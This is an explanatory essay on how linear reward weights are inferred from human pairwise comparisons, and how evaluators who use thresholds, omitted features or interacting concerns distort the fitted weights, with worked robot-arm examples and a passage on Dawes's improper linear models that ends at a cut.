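# How human evaluators depart from linear reward models, and what this does to the inferred weights

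## How a linear reward is inferred from human comparisons

Reward learning methods, used in robotics and machine learning, infer a numerical score, called the *reward*, from what a person chooses or does. A machine can then try to maximise this reward. Designers infer the reward because people who perform a task well often cannot write down what makes one performance better than another. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could confidently say how much weight each should get.

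In a common version of the method, a person (the *evaluator*) sees two behaviours and picks the better one. The designer has already chosen some *features*, measured quantities such as distance or time, and a program fits a reward to these choices as a weighted sum of the features. The weights should then represent how much the evaluator cares about each feature, but only if the evaluator judges roughly as the model assumes. People depart from the model in several ways, which distort the weights differently.

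Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall, in 1973, with treating an item's strength as a linear combination of features. In robotics, the linear reward came from work on demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng assumed that an expert tries, not necessarily successfully, to maximise a weighted sum of known features, and they searched for a way of acting whose feature totals matched the expert's. Their algorithm is guaranteed to perform about as well as the expert, but it may not find the expert's weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a probability model in which a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises, which let them fit weights to imperfect behaviour. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017),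 in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons instead, because people find it hard to guide a many-jointed arm through the motion they want and hard to give a numerical score to a motion they see. Their system chose which pairs to show (its *queries*) so that each answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

### A mug, a laptop and two features

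Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. The arm can pass close to the laptop, or keep farther away and arrive later. Scenes like this are common in the literature. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) includes a simulated person who corrects an arm carrying coffee over a laptop, with "velocity" and "laptop" as the two features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a coffee-carrying arm with more features. Two are enough here, clearance from the laptop and travel time.

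A complete motion of the arm is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states. Features attach to states, and the program adds them up along the way. Say the controller logs ten waypoints. At each one it records a tenth of the distance between mug and laptop, and the seconds since the previous waypoint. The ten distance entries then sum to the average clearance and the ten time entries to the total travel time. Writing φ for the resulting pair of totals and w for the pair of weights, the reward of a trajectory is

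R = w·φ = (weight on clearance × clearance) + (weight on time × travel time).

In this example, clearance is measured in tens of centimetres and has a weight of 1, while travel time is measured in seconds and has a weight of −0.25. A wide path A, with an average clearance of 30 cm and a travel time of 10 seconds, has a reward of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. A direct path B, with an average clearance of 10 cm and a travel time of 6 seconds, has a reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is 1 lower than path A's.

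### From one answer to a revised belief

The program sees no rewards, only answers, so it needs a *choice rule* that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β [R(A) − R(B)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. The *rationality parameter* β controls how closely choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the evaluator chooses at random, and at a very large β the evaluator nearly always chooses the option with the higher reward. With β = 1, a reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The exponential rule of Ziebart and colleagues reduces to this formula when there are two paths to choose from.

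We can then infer the weights with Bayes' rule. For example, suppose the evaluator is one of three equally likely types, who value clearance equally but differ in how much they mind waiting. Path A has 20 cm more clearance than path B but takes 4 seconds longer, and the evaluator picks A.

| Candidate | Weights (per 10 cm, per second) | R(A) − R(B) | Chance of picking A | Belief before | Belief after |
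|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, −0.25 | +1 | 73% | 33% | 49% |
| Balanced | 1, −0.50 | 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Hurried | 1, −0.75 | −1 | 27% | 33% | 18% |

To get each entry in the last column, we multiply the prior belief by the chance of the observed answer, then divide by the sum of the three products so that the column totals 100%. The hurried candidate remains plausible because a hurried person picks the wide path about one time in four. An answer to a two-way question can provide at most one bit of information, and this one removed only about a tenth of a bit of uncertainty, which is why so much effort goes into choosing good queries.

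Real systems work with a continuum of weights instead of three. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, start from a uniform belief over the permitted weights, apply the same update after every answer and draw random samples from the result, using 100 queries for each participant in a driving simulator. For n answers the *likelihood* of a set of weights is the product of the n individual probabilities,

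L(w) = σ(β z₁ w·Δφ₁) × … × σ(β zₙ w·Δφₙ),

where Δφ is the difference in feature totals between the two options of a query, and z is +1 if the evaluator took the first option and −1 otherwise. Anyone who has met logistic regression will recognise it: the inputs are feature differences, the outcomes are choices, and the coefficients are the weights.

### A weight is an exchange rate

A weight of 1 on clearance means very little by itself because it depends on the units. If the gap is measured in metres rather than in units of 10 cm, the same evaluator has a weight of 10. Rescaling the whole reward also changes the weights, but it doesn't change the ratio of two weights, which is the rate at which the evaluator will give up one feature for another. The careful candidate accepts up to 4 extra seconds for 10 cm of clearance, the balanced one 2 seconds and the hurried one about 1.3.

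Every query therefore presents a trade between time and distance. Path A trades 4 seconds for 20 cm, or 2 seconds per 10 cm, so an evaluator who chooses it probably values 10 cm at more than 2 seconds. If the evaluator then declines to trade 3 seconds for 10 cm, they probably value 10 cm at less than 3 seconds. In the three-candidate example, that second answer lowers the probability of the careful candidate back to 38% and raises that of the balanced one to 37%.

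The taxi study of Ziebart and colleagues applies the same reading to real data. They fitted weights on 22 road and turn features to GPS traces of over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers, then converted the weights to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. Each additional road segment in a route carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds beyond the effects of its length and type, which indicates a mild dislike of routes made up of many short streets.

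### What comparisons cannot pin down

The likelihood depends on β and w only through their product. For example, weights of (1, −0.25) with β = 1 give the same probabilities for every query as weights of (2, −0.5) with β = 0.5. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish an evaluator with strong preferences and noisy answers from one with weaker preferences and more consistent answers. The exchange rate, 4 seconds per 10 cm, is the same for both.

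Researchers fix the scale of the weights by convention. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer a user's weights on up to 29 quality scores for generated text, using a temperature τ = 1/β. They note that multiplying w and τ by the same positive number changes no choice probability, so they require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. If time saved is counted as a good, so that both weights are positive, the careful evaluator's weights of (1, 0.25) with β = 1 become (0.8, 0.2) with β = 1.25. Merker and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at one. Katz and colleagues leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reaches the same convention by deriving the Bradley-Terry model as the special case of a noisy reward in which the noise is logistic with a scale of 1.

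Shen and colleagues rescale their feature differences so that the weighted sum always lies between −1 and 1. Fixing β at 1 as well would limit predicted probabilities to between 27% and 73%, even for a user whose choices are perfectly consistent, so they estimate β along with the weights.

The length of the weight vector carries no information about trade-offs, so researchers who test these methods on simulated evaluators often compare only the directions of the true and recovered weights. The usual measure, *alignment*, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that estimates with the same alignment can lead to paths of different quality. For true weights of (0.5, 0.5), the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98. In one path-planning task, the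 first estimate led to a path with a relative reward of 0.98, where 1 is the best attainable, and the second to a path with 0.92.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that the model depends only on differences between scores, so the answers also cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. A more practical problem arises when the queries always vary features together. Suppose every wider path takes exactly 2 seconds longer per extra 10 cm of clearance. The answers then depend only on the weight on clearance plus twice the weight on time. That sum is 0.5 for an evaluator with weights of 1 on clearance and −0.25 on time, and also for one with weights of 2 and −0.75, although the first would wait up to 4 seconds for an extra 10 cm and the second less than 3. Shen and colleagues prove the general result that the likelihood contains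 no information about directions in which the queries never differ, so more comparisons of the same kind do not help.

### Four assumptions about the evaluator

So far we have assumed that the evaluator's answers come from σ(β w·Δφ). Using this formula means making four assumptions about the evaluator, and the program will return weights whether or not those assumptions are true.

*The features are complete.* The model assumes that nothing outside the feature list affects the evaluator's answer. An evaluator violates this assumption if she rejects the wide path because it swings hot coffee past her elbow, since neither clearance from the laptop nor travel time depends on where she is sitting. In the coffee scene of Merker and colleagues, distance to the person and the tilt of the cup both matter, so the two features used here would be incomplete. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning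 from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, consider such gaps unavoidable in practice, because robots will meet tasks whose features nobody programmed.

*The reward changes linearly with each feature.* If the feature is the distance between a mug and a laptop, ten extra centimetres add the same reward whether the mug starts 5 cm away or 80 cm away. Most people would care about the extra distance at 5 cm and not notice it at 80 cm. The reward doesn't have to be linear in the raw measurement from which the feature is computed, so a designer who knows the shape of people's preferences can build it into the feature beforehand. Katz and colleagues did this for speed, using the negative squared difference from a target speed, which penalises driving too slowly as well as too fast. If the designer guesses the shape wrongly, the feature will still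 misrepresent people's preferences.

A linear reward assumes that the effects of its features add, so the value of extra clearance cannot depend on how fast the arm is moving. But someone watching the arm may well accept a close pass when it moves slowly and want much more room when it moves fast. For that person, an extra 10 cm is worth more on a fast trip than on a slow one, and no single pair of weights can represent both values, even if the designer applies a nonlinear function to each feature separately.

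*Choices follow the assumed rule.* The probability of an answer depends only on the reward difference, with the same β for every query, and each answer is independent of earlier ones. An evaluator who watches the laptop and doesn't notice that one path took 4 seconds longer breaks this rule, even if she minds waiting as much as anyone. Merker and colleagues observe that the standard model does not explicitly model attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three options, in which the evaluator slightly prefers A to B and A to C but strongly prefers B to C. Someone who ranks them A, B, C and judges the last pair more consistently would answer this way, yet the best Bradley-Terry fit with a single β ranks B first.

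A linear model can represent unusual preferences. Some pair of weights exactly matches an evaluator who would wait a full minute for one more centimetre of clearance, and an evaluator who does not care about the laptop at all has a weight of zero on clearance. An occasional contradictory answer is also consistent with the model, because β allows for it. An evaluator who enjoys watching the mug skim past the keyboard needs a negative weight on clearance, which the general model permits, but the versions used by Katz and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues allow only non-negative weights. Pooling answers from different evaluators does violate the model. The careful and the hurried evaluator each fit it perfectly, but their pooled answers do not, because an average of two logistic curves with different weights is not itself a logistic curve of that form.

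## How a wrong model of the evaluator shifts the recovered weights

If an evaluator does not judge by a weighted sum, collecting more answers does not correct the fitted weights. The weights converge to values that depend on both how the evaluator chooses and which queries the evaluator answers.

### Where the fit settles

Suppose an evaluator picks the first option of a query with probability p, by any process whatever. For the same query, the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward predicts σ(w·Δφ), taking β as 1 because only its product with w matters. As answers accumulate, the average log-likelihood per answer approaches

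average over queries of [p log σ(w·Δφ) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(w·Δφ))].

Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make this average as large as possible. To find them, we differentiate with respect to w. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(x)) is −σ(x), so each query contributes p(1 − σ) − (1 − p)σ, which simplifies to p − σ, multiplied by Δφ. At the maximum these contributions average to zero:

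average over queries of [p − σ(w·Δφ)] Δφ = 0.

Each feature has one such equation. The log-likelihood is concave, so the equations have at most one solution as long as the queries vary the features separately.

The bracket is the model's error on a query, the true choice probability minus the modelled one. At the recovered weights, these errors, each multiplied by its query's feature difference, average to zero across the queries. The model may still predict too high a probability on some queries and too low a probability on others. If the evaluator follows the model, every error is zero at the true weights, so the average is zero for any set of queries. For any other evaluator, the weights that make the average zero usually depend on how often each query comes up.

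*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) gives the general theory. Under regularity conditions, maximum likelihood in a wrong model converges to the parameters whose predictions are closest to the truth. Statisticians call these the pseudo-true parameters, and for a linear reward we can call them the *best-fitting wrong weights*. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the modelled one, which is zero only when the two agree everywhere. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the result by splitting the average log-likelihood into a part that does not depend on the parameters and a part equal to minus this divergence, so maximizing the likelihood minimizes the divergence.

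As answers come in, a Bayesian program's belief narrows around the best-fitting weights even when the model is wrong, so a narrow belief doesn't show that the model is right. The usual standard error has a similar weakness, because its formula assumes a correct model. The lecture notes replace this formula with a "sandwich" formula, which estimates the spread from the data without that assumption. This gives a valid margin of error around the best-fitting wrong weights, but it doesn't measure how far those weights are from what the evaluator cares about.

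### A threshold, and the range of the queries

Suppose an evaluator wants the mug to stay at least 30 cm from the laptop and does not care about clearance beyond that. Below 30 cm, each extra 10 cm adds 1 to her reward. The program asks her two kinds of query, each comparing two paths with equal travel times. The short query offers clearances of 20 cm and 30 cm, and the long query offers 20 cm and 50 cm. In both, the path with more clearance is better by 1, so she picks it 73% of the time. But the linear model has a feature difference of 1 for the short query and 3 for the long one, so no single weight gives 73% for both.

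The fitted weight depends on the mix of queries. If the two kinds of query are equally common, the weight is 0.41, and the model predicts 60% for the short query, which is 13 points too low, and 77% for the long query, which is a little over 4 points too high. These errors balance in the fit because the long query's feature difference is three times as large, so its error counts three times as much.

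| Share of long queries | Fitted weight per 10 cm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.33 |

The evaluator behaves identically in every row.

The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose she gives each path a score equal to its reward, and the designer fits a straight line with a constant term to the scores by least squares. The balancing condition has the same form, but true and predicted ratings replace true and predicted probabilities. The slope is 1 per 10 cm if the clearances are spread evenly from 0 to 30 cm, 0.5 per 10 cm if they are spread evenly from 0 to 60 cm, and 0 if they are spread evenly from 30 to 60 cm.

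The middle figure comes from averaging. Over an evenly spread range, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the local slopes, with each point weighted by its distance from the bottom of the range times its distance from the top. The local slope is 1 below 30 cm and 0 above. Since 30 cm is halfway up a 60 cm range, the average is one half. If the threshold lies at a fraction t of a range that starts at zero, the slope is 3t² − 2t³. Stretching the range to 90 cm puts the threshold a third of the way up and lowers the slope to 0.26.

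Suppose that travel time varies independently of clearance in these scenes and that each second lowers a path's value to her by 0.25. The weight on time then stays at −0.25 in all three fits, so the inferred time she would wait for another 10 cm of clearance is 4 seconds, 2 seconds or zero, depending on the range of clearances shown. She would in fact wait up to 4 seconds for 10 cm below the threshold and no time above it. A designer who showed narrow paths to one person and a full range to another could conclude that the first cares twice as much about the laptop, even if the two have the same preferences.

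*Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that the best-fitting least-squares line depends on how the inputs are distributed if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to other kinds of regression. Textbook regression conditions on the inputs without modeling how they arose. This is harmless when the model is correct, but *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls it "perilous" when the model is wrong.

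### A missing feature that moves with a measured one

Now suppose the evaluator does add up features, but the program measures only one of them, a path's clearance from the laptop. She also rates paths by how near the hot coffee comes to her elbow. Each 10 cm of clearance raises her rating by 1.0, and each unit of nearness lowers it by 1.5. The wide paths run on her side of the desk, so an extra 10 cm of clearance brings, on average, 0.8 more units of nearness.

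We can write nearness as 0.8 × clearance plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with clearance. Her rating is then

1.0 × clearance − 1.5 × (0.8 × clearance + remainder) = −0.2 × clearance − 1.5 × remainder.

Least squares recovers the clearance coefficient in this rewritten equation, 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.8 = −0.2. This weight has the wrong sign, so a robot that maximised the fitted reward would carry the mug closer to the laptop, although its owner wants it farther away. In general, the recovered weight equals the true weight plus the omitted feature's weight times the rate at which the omitted feature rises with the measured one. In this scene, the sign flips when that rate exceeds two thirds.

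The error can also spread to other weights. If paths of equal clearance come 0.1 units nearer to her elbow for each extra second they take, the fitted weight on time moves from −0.25 to −0.40, which overstates how much she dislikes extra time.

The weight of −0.2 correctly predicts her ratings for the scenes she rated, where she gives wider paths slightly lower ratings on average. A designer who tested the fit on held-out ratings from the same desk would find nothing wrong with the sign. But if she leaves the room, another 10 cm of clearance is worth +1.0, and the fitted reward still subtracts 0.2. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the same pattern in rewards learned from comparisons. A learned reward can predict held-out preferences almost perfectly by relying on variables that are only correlated with the true causes. A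 machine that maximises this reward then moves into situations where the correlation no longer holds, and performs badly by the true reward.

### A missing feature that moves on its own

The size of this error depends on how the desk is arranged. If the evaluator's chair stood in a random place in each scene, wide paths would pass her elbow no more often than direct ones, and the average of 0.8 units per 10 cm would drop to zero. A regression on ratings would then give a clearance weight of 1.0. The omitted feature would add scatter to the ratings without biasing the weight.

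When weights are inferred from comparisons, however, an omitted feature changes them even if it is unrelated to everything the program measures. Yatchew and Griliches (1985) derived this effect in *Specification Error in Probit Models*. Cramer (2006) retraces the argument in *Robustness of Logit Analysis* and tests it by simulation.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator in effect adds logistic noise to the reward difference before choosing, with a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. An omitted feature adds more noise. If its contribution to the reward difference has a standard deviation of 2 and is independent of the measured features, the combined noise has a standard deviation of √(3.29 + 4) = 2.70. The fitted model still fixes the standard deviation at 1.81, so it can match the noisier choices only with smaller weights, which shrink to about 1.81/2.70 = 0.67 times their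 true values.

This calculation treats the combined disturbance as if it were still logistic. To check how much that matters, Cramer simulated 100 sets of 3,000 choices and fitted the model to each set with and without one of two equally important features. The formula gives a factor of 0.70 in his set-up. The simulated factor averaged 0.66, about 5% lower, when the omitted feature had a normal distribution, and between 0.68 and 0.70 for most of the other distributions he tried. The exception was a feature with two equally common values, which gave 0.61. Applying the 5% correction to the example above gives 0.64, so the factor is roughly 0.65.

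An evaluator with true weights of 1 on clearance and −0.25 on time would then appear to have weights of about 0.65 and −0.16. The exchange rate is still 4 seconds per 10 cm, because both weights shrank by the same factor. We cannot tell her apart from an evaluator with no hidden concerns and a lower β. Cramer also found that the average effect of one feature on the choice probability stayed at 0.129 when the other was dropped from the model. The shrinkage does little harm when predicting choices in similar scenes or ranking paths by the measured features.

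Unmeasured differences between paths matter when comparing the weights of different people or scenes. Two evaluators may care equally about a laptop, but if one sits in a busy kitchen, where many unmeasured things vary from path to path, her fitted weights will be smaller. A designer could mistake the smaller weights for indifference or carelessness.

When a model of choices omits a feature that is partly related to a measured one, the part that the measured feature predicts shifts that feature's weight, and the rest shrinks the weight toward zero. If the evaluator in the elbow example compared paths instead of rating them, and the unpredictable part of her concern had a standard deviation of 2, the shift would move the weight on clearance from 1.0 to −0.2, and the shrinkage would then bring it to about −0.13.

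### An evaluator who wants both

In the examples so far, a feature's value never depended on another feature. Suppose instead that an evaluator rates a path 1 if it both stays clear of the laptop and keeps the cup level, and 0 otherwise. The two features matter to her in the same way. The designer codes each feature as 1 or 0 and fits a weighted sum by least squares, without a constant term. The robot is good at avoiding the laptop but bad at keeping the cup level.

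| Path | Number shown | Her rating | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the laptop, cup tilted | 30 | 0 | 1/7 |
| Close to the laptop, cup level | 10 | 0 | 3/7 |
| Clear of the laptop, cup level | 10 | 1 | 4/7 |

The fitted weights are 1/7 for staying clear and 3/7 for keeping the cup level, which would mean that a level cup matters three times as much to her. These weights satisfy the balancing condition, since the errors add up to 30 × (−1/7) + 10 × 3/7 = 0 among the paths that stay clear of the laptop and 10 × (−3/7) + 10 × 3/7 = 0 among the paths with a level cup. The 30 failures that stayed clear of the laptop lower the weight on staying clear, although each failed because of the tilted cup. With equal numbers of all three kinds of path, both weights would be 1/3.

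The missing constant term is only one cause of the unequal weights. If the designer adds a constant and the sample also contains 10 paths that fail on both counts, the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, which are closer together but still unequal.

This example illustrates Proposition 4.3 of *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026). Kitch and Shah assume only that an evaluator never rates an option lower for having more of a feature, which is a weaker condition than linearity. They wrote the paper partly in response to interviews in which half of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. The proposition shows that, for binary features and ratings without noise, two features that an evaluator treats identically can receive different weights, as in the example above. It also shows that a feature the evaluator cares less about can receive a larger weight than one they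 care more about.

In their example of a reversal, an evaluator gives 1 to an option with both features, 1/4 to an option with only the first, and 0 to an option with only the second. The first feature is worth more on its own. But if the sample contains no options with only the second feature, least squares gives the first a weight of 1/4 and the second a weight of 3/4. The reversal can also occur when the sample includes some of these options. With 30 options that have only the first feature, 5 that have only the second and 10 that have both, the weights are 0.325 and 0.45, still in the wrong order.

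Kitch and Shah apply this to a 2023 study by Lane and colleagues, in which evaluators judged proposed solutions for feasibility and novelty. Lane and colleagues concluded from regression coefficients that evaluators with expertise in only one of the relevant fields put more weight on novelty than evaluators with expertise in both. Kitch and Shah point out that the reverse could be true if preferences are not linear and some combinations of scores are more common than others. They prove that a reversal is possible but do not show that it happened in that study or how often it happens elsewhere. A researcher could check for this risk by counting how many options have each combination of features, since Kitch and Shah's examples depend on those counts being uneven.

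Comparisons can produce an even larger gap. Suppose the evaluator who wants both features compares two paths with a tilted cup, one that stays clear of the laptop and one that passes close to it. Neither is acceptable, so she picks at random. She then compares a level cup with a tilted one on paths that stay clear of the laptop, and picks the level cup 73% of the time. Fitting only these two comparisons would give a weight of 0 to staying clear and 1 to a level cup. If the cup were level in the first comparison and both paths passed close to the laptop in the second, the weights would swap.

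### When the ratios survive a wrong choice rule

The independent omitted feature shrank the recovered weights without changing the exchange rate. Econometricians have worked out more generally when the exchange rate is preserved. They consider an evaluator whose choice depends on the features only through the weighted sum w·Δφ, but whose choice probability is not a logistic function of that sum. For example, she might answer a fifth of the queries at random because she has stopped watching.

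Ruud gave conditions for this case in 1983. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, allowed the true curve to be arbitrary and covered any fit that minimises a convex criterion, including least squares and logistic regression. Under their conditions, the fitted weights converge to the true weights multiplied by a single constant, so the ratios between weights are correct.

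The demanding condition concerns how feature differences vary across queries. Suppose the queries are grouped by their true reward difference, V = w·Δφ. The average difference in clearance within each group must lie on a straight line when plotted against V, and so must the averages for time and every other feature. This holds whatever the true weights are if the feature differences have a normal distribution, or any other distribution whose contours are ellipses.

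It is possible to see why this works from the balancing condition. Assume that each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, so that the straight lines pass through zero. Now try weights equal to some constant c times the true ones. The model's error on a query is then the true probability at V minus σ(cV), which depends on V alone. In the equation for clearance, we can therefore replace each difference in clearance by its average at that V, which is a fixed number times V. The equation becomes

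(fixed number) × average of [P(V) − σ(cV)] V = 0,

where P(V) is the true probability of choosing the first option. The equation for time is the same apart from its fixed number, and so is every other equation. A single value of c can solve them all.

This argument does not yet show that such a c exists, or that it is positive. A negative c would reverse every fitted preference. Chang, Park and Yan (2025) prove both points in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, noting that Ruud assumed a solution exists and that Li and Duan did not guarantee its sign. At c = 0, the model predicts 50% for every choice. If an evaluator picks the better option more often than not, P(V) − ½ has the same sign as V, so the average of [P(V) − ½]V is positive. At a very large c, the model's predictions are nearly certain, and so more extreme than the choice rates of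 anyone who sometimes errs. The same average, with the model's prediction in place of ½, is then negative, so it must cross zero at some positive c in between.

Cramer fitted the logistic model to simulated choices with two independent, normally distributed features, each with a true weight of 1, and varied the distribution of the disturbance. The estimated weight was 0.96 with a normal disturbance, 1.04 with a lognormal one, and still 0.84 with one that had only two possible values. The two features' estimated weights were almost identical in each case, so their ratio stayed close to 1.

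This protection can fail when the program chooses its queries. Take the evaluator who answers a fifth of the queries at random and otherwise follows the logistic rule, with weights of 1 on clearance and −0.25 on time. The program repeatedly asks her two questions. In the first, the options take the same time but differ by 10 cm of clearance, which gives a reward difference of 1. In the second, they have the same clearance but differ by 12 seconds, which gives a reward difference of 3. The random answers lower the rate at which she picks the better option from 73% to 68% on the first question and from 95% to 86% on the second.

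The program fits each weight from its own question. It infers a weight of 0.78 on clearance from the 68% and a weight of −0.15 on time from the 86%. The resulting exchange rate is 5.1 seconds per 10 cm, although the true rate is 4. Random answers shrink the inferred reward difference more when the true difference is large, and in this set of queries all the large differences concern time. If the time question had involved 4 seconds, both true reward differences would have been 1 and the inferred exchange rate would have been exactly 4.

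Real features often violate the condition too. Binary features do not have an elliptical distribution, and the geometry of a desk can tie travel time to clearance along a curve. Li (1997), in *Nonlinear Confounding in High-Dimensional Regression*, observes that nonlinear patterns among measured variables are not uncommon, and develops a theory of the difficulties they cause. One remedy, which Chang and colleagues take from later work by Ruud and by Newey and Ruud, is to weight the observations so that they resemble a sample from a normal distribution. Each weight is the normal density at that observation divided by an estimate of the actual density there. This requires some observations in every region that the normal distribution covers, because weighting cannot make up for missing queries.

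The condition also does not help with most of the evaluators described above. If an evaluator has a threshold at 30 cm, wants both features together, or worries about an elbow that wide paths tend to approach, her choices depend on more than the weighted sum of the measured features, so well-spread queries will not recover her exchange rates. The result also fails if her carelessness depends on something other than the reward difference, as it would if she watched short videos closely and lost interest in long ones. Beyond these particular examples, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of the evaluator can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

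### Queries the program chooses

Some systems choose their own queries. The system of Sadigh and colleagues chose queries to rule out as many candidate weights as possible, while *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes systems that choose the queries expected to give the most information about the reward. Both kinds calculate a query's value from the model of the evaluator they are fitting. If that model is correct, the choice of queries affects how fast the weights converge but not where they end up, because the true weights balance the errors for any set of queries. If the model is wrong, different queries generally lead to different weights.

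For the evaluator with the 30 cm threshold, the fitted clearance weight can depend on an arbitrary choice of query. Suppose she dislikes each second by 0.25, and the program already knows this. It can ask whether she would accept 4 extra seconds to go from 20 to 30 cm, or whether she would accept them to go from 40 to 50 cm. Both queries have the same feature differences, 10 cm and 4 seconds, so any criterion computed from the linear model gives them the same score and provides no reason to prefer either or to mix them. But she accepts the first trade half the time and the second only 27% of the time. The program therefore fits a clearance weight of 1 if it always asks the first query and 0 if it always asks the second.

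Active selection also loses the protection that Li and Duan's result offers against a wrong choice rule. Their result requires random sampling from a suitable distribution, but an active program picks each query based on earlier answers, and its selection criterion does not ensure that the averages fall on straight lines. A designer who wants that protection could draw some queries at random from an elliptical distribution and fit the weights to those alone, but this would require asking more questions.

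*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) studies this problem with simulated people who choose between two options according to cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice under risk in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The program fits expected utility theory to their choices, and the simulated people's parameters are set so that no version of that theory could reproduce those choices. The study's hypothesis was that this mismatch would bias actively chosen samples, and that assuming noisier choices would reduce the bias, because the program would then update less on each answer and concentrate its later queries more slowly.

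*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) compared active and random queries for simulated people who judge by a shallow decision tree, while the fitted model assumes that features add up. With many features, a Bayesian active method was marginally more accurate than random queries after 30 comparisons, but with few features, both active methods in the study usually did about as well as random queries or worse. Across the kinds of mismatch tested, active selection did worse relative to random selection as the simulated person's true preferences moved further from the assumed model. These figures measure how well the fitted model predicts choices, not how far the individual weights moved. They do count against the usual reason for choosing queries actively, which is to learn more from the same number of answers.

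## The case for keeping the linear model

A weighted sum can predict well even when its weights are wrong. The best evidence comes from psychology, where researchers have compared simple formulas with expert judges since the 1950s.

### Judges against formulas

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes five studies in which people and linear models predicted the same outcomes. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had summarised these studies in 1974. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality test to predict whether each patient would later be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. In two others, 80 graduate students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 Illinois psychology students from ten measures, including test scores and ratings by peers. A fourth compared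 an Oregon admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the ratings that faculty gave the same people as students. In the last, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness.

Dawes and Corrigan first fitted a weighted sum to each judge's predictions and used it in place of the judge. This *model of the judge* is the method most similar to a learned reward. They then tried weights that did not depend on the judge. They standardised the features (rescaled each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), chose the sign of each weight by common sense, and drew its size at random, 10,000 times per dataset. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes. The last column is for weights fitted to some of the outcomes and tested on others.

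| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

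The linear model of the judge did better than the judge in all five tasks, although it contained only the judge's own policy. Dawes had earlier attributed this to noise in the judgments. A judge may be tired or have just read an unusually strong application, and a fitted linear model averages out such influences. The random weights undermined that explanation, because on average they did about as well as the weights fitted to the judges. Most of what the fitted models had learned from the judges was whether each feature should raise or lower the score.

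The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, but the general pattern has held up. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found that consistently applied random weights outperformed experts' hiring judgments across three datasets totaling 847 people.

These studies all had an outcome to check against, such as a grade. Reward learning often has no such outcome, because the evaluator's preferences are what the designer wants to know. A formula that predicts grades better than a judge does is not necessarily closer to what the judge values. The evidence does support the more modest claims that fitting a linear model removes some of an evaluator's random inconsistency, and that a linear model with rough weights can rank options almost as well as one with the right weights.

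### Why adding works

Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what information to look at but poor at combining it. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. A regression on the features those doctors had coded predicted how long the patients survived, while their overall ratings did not.

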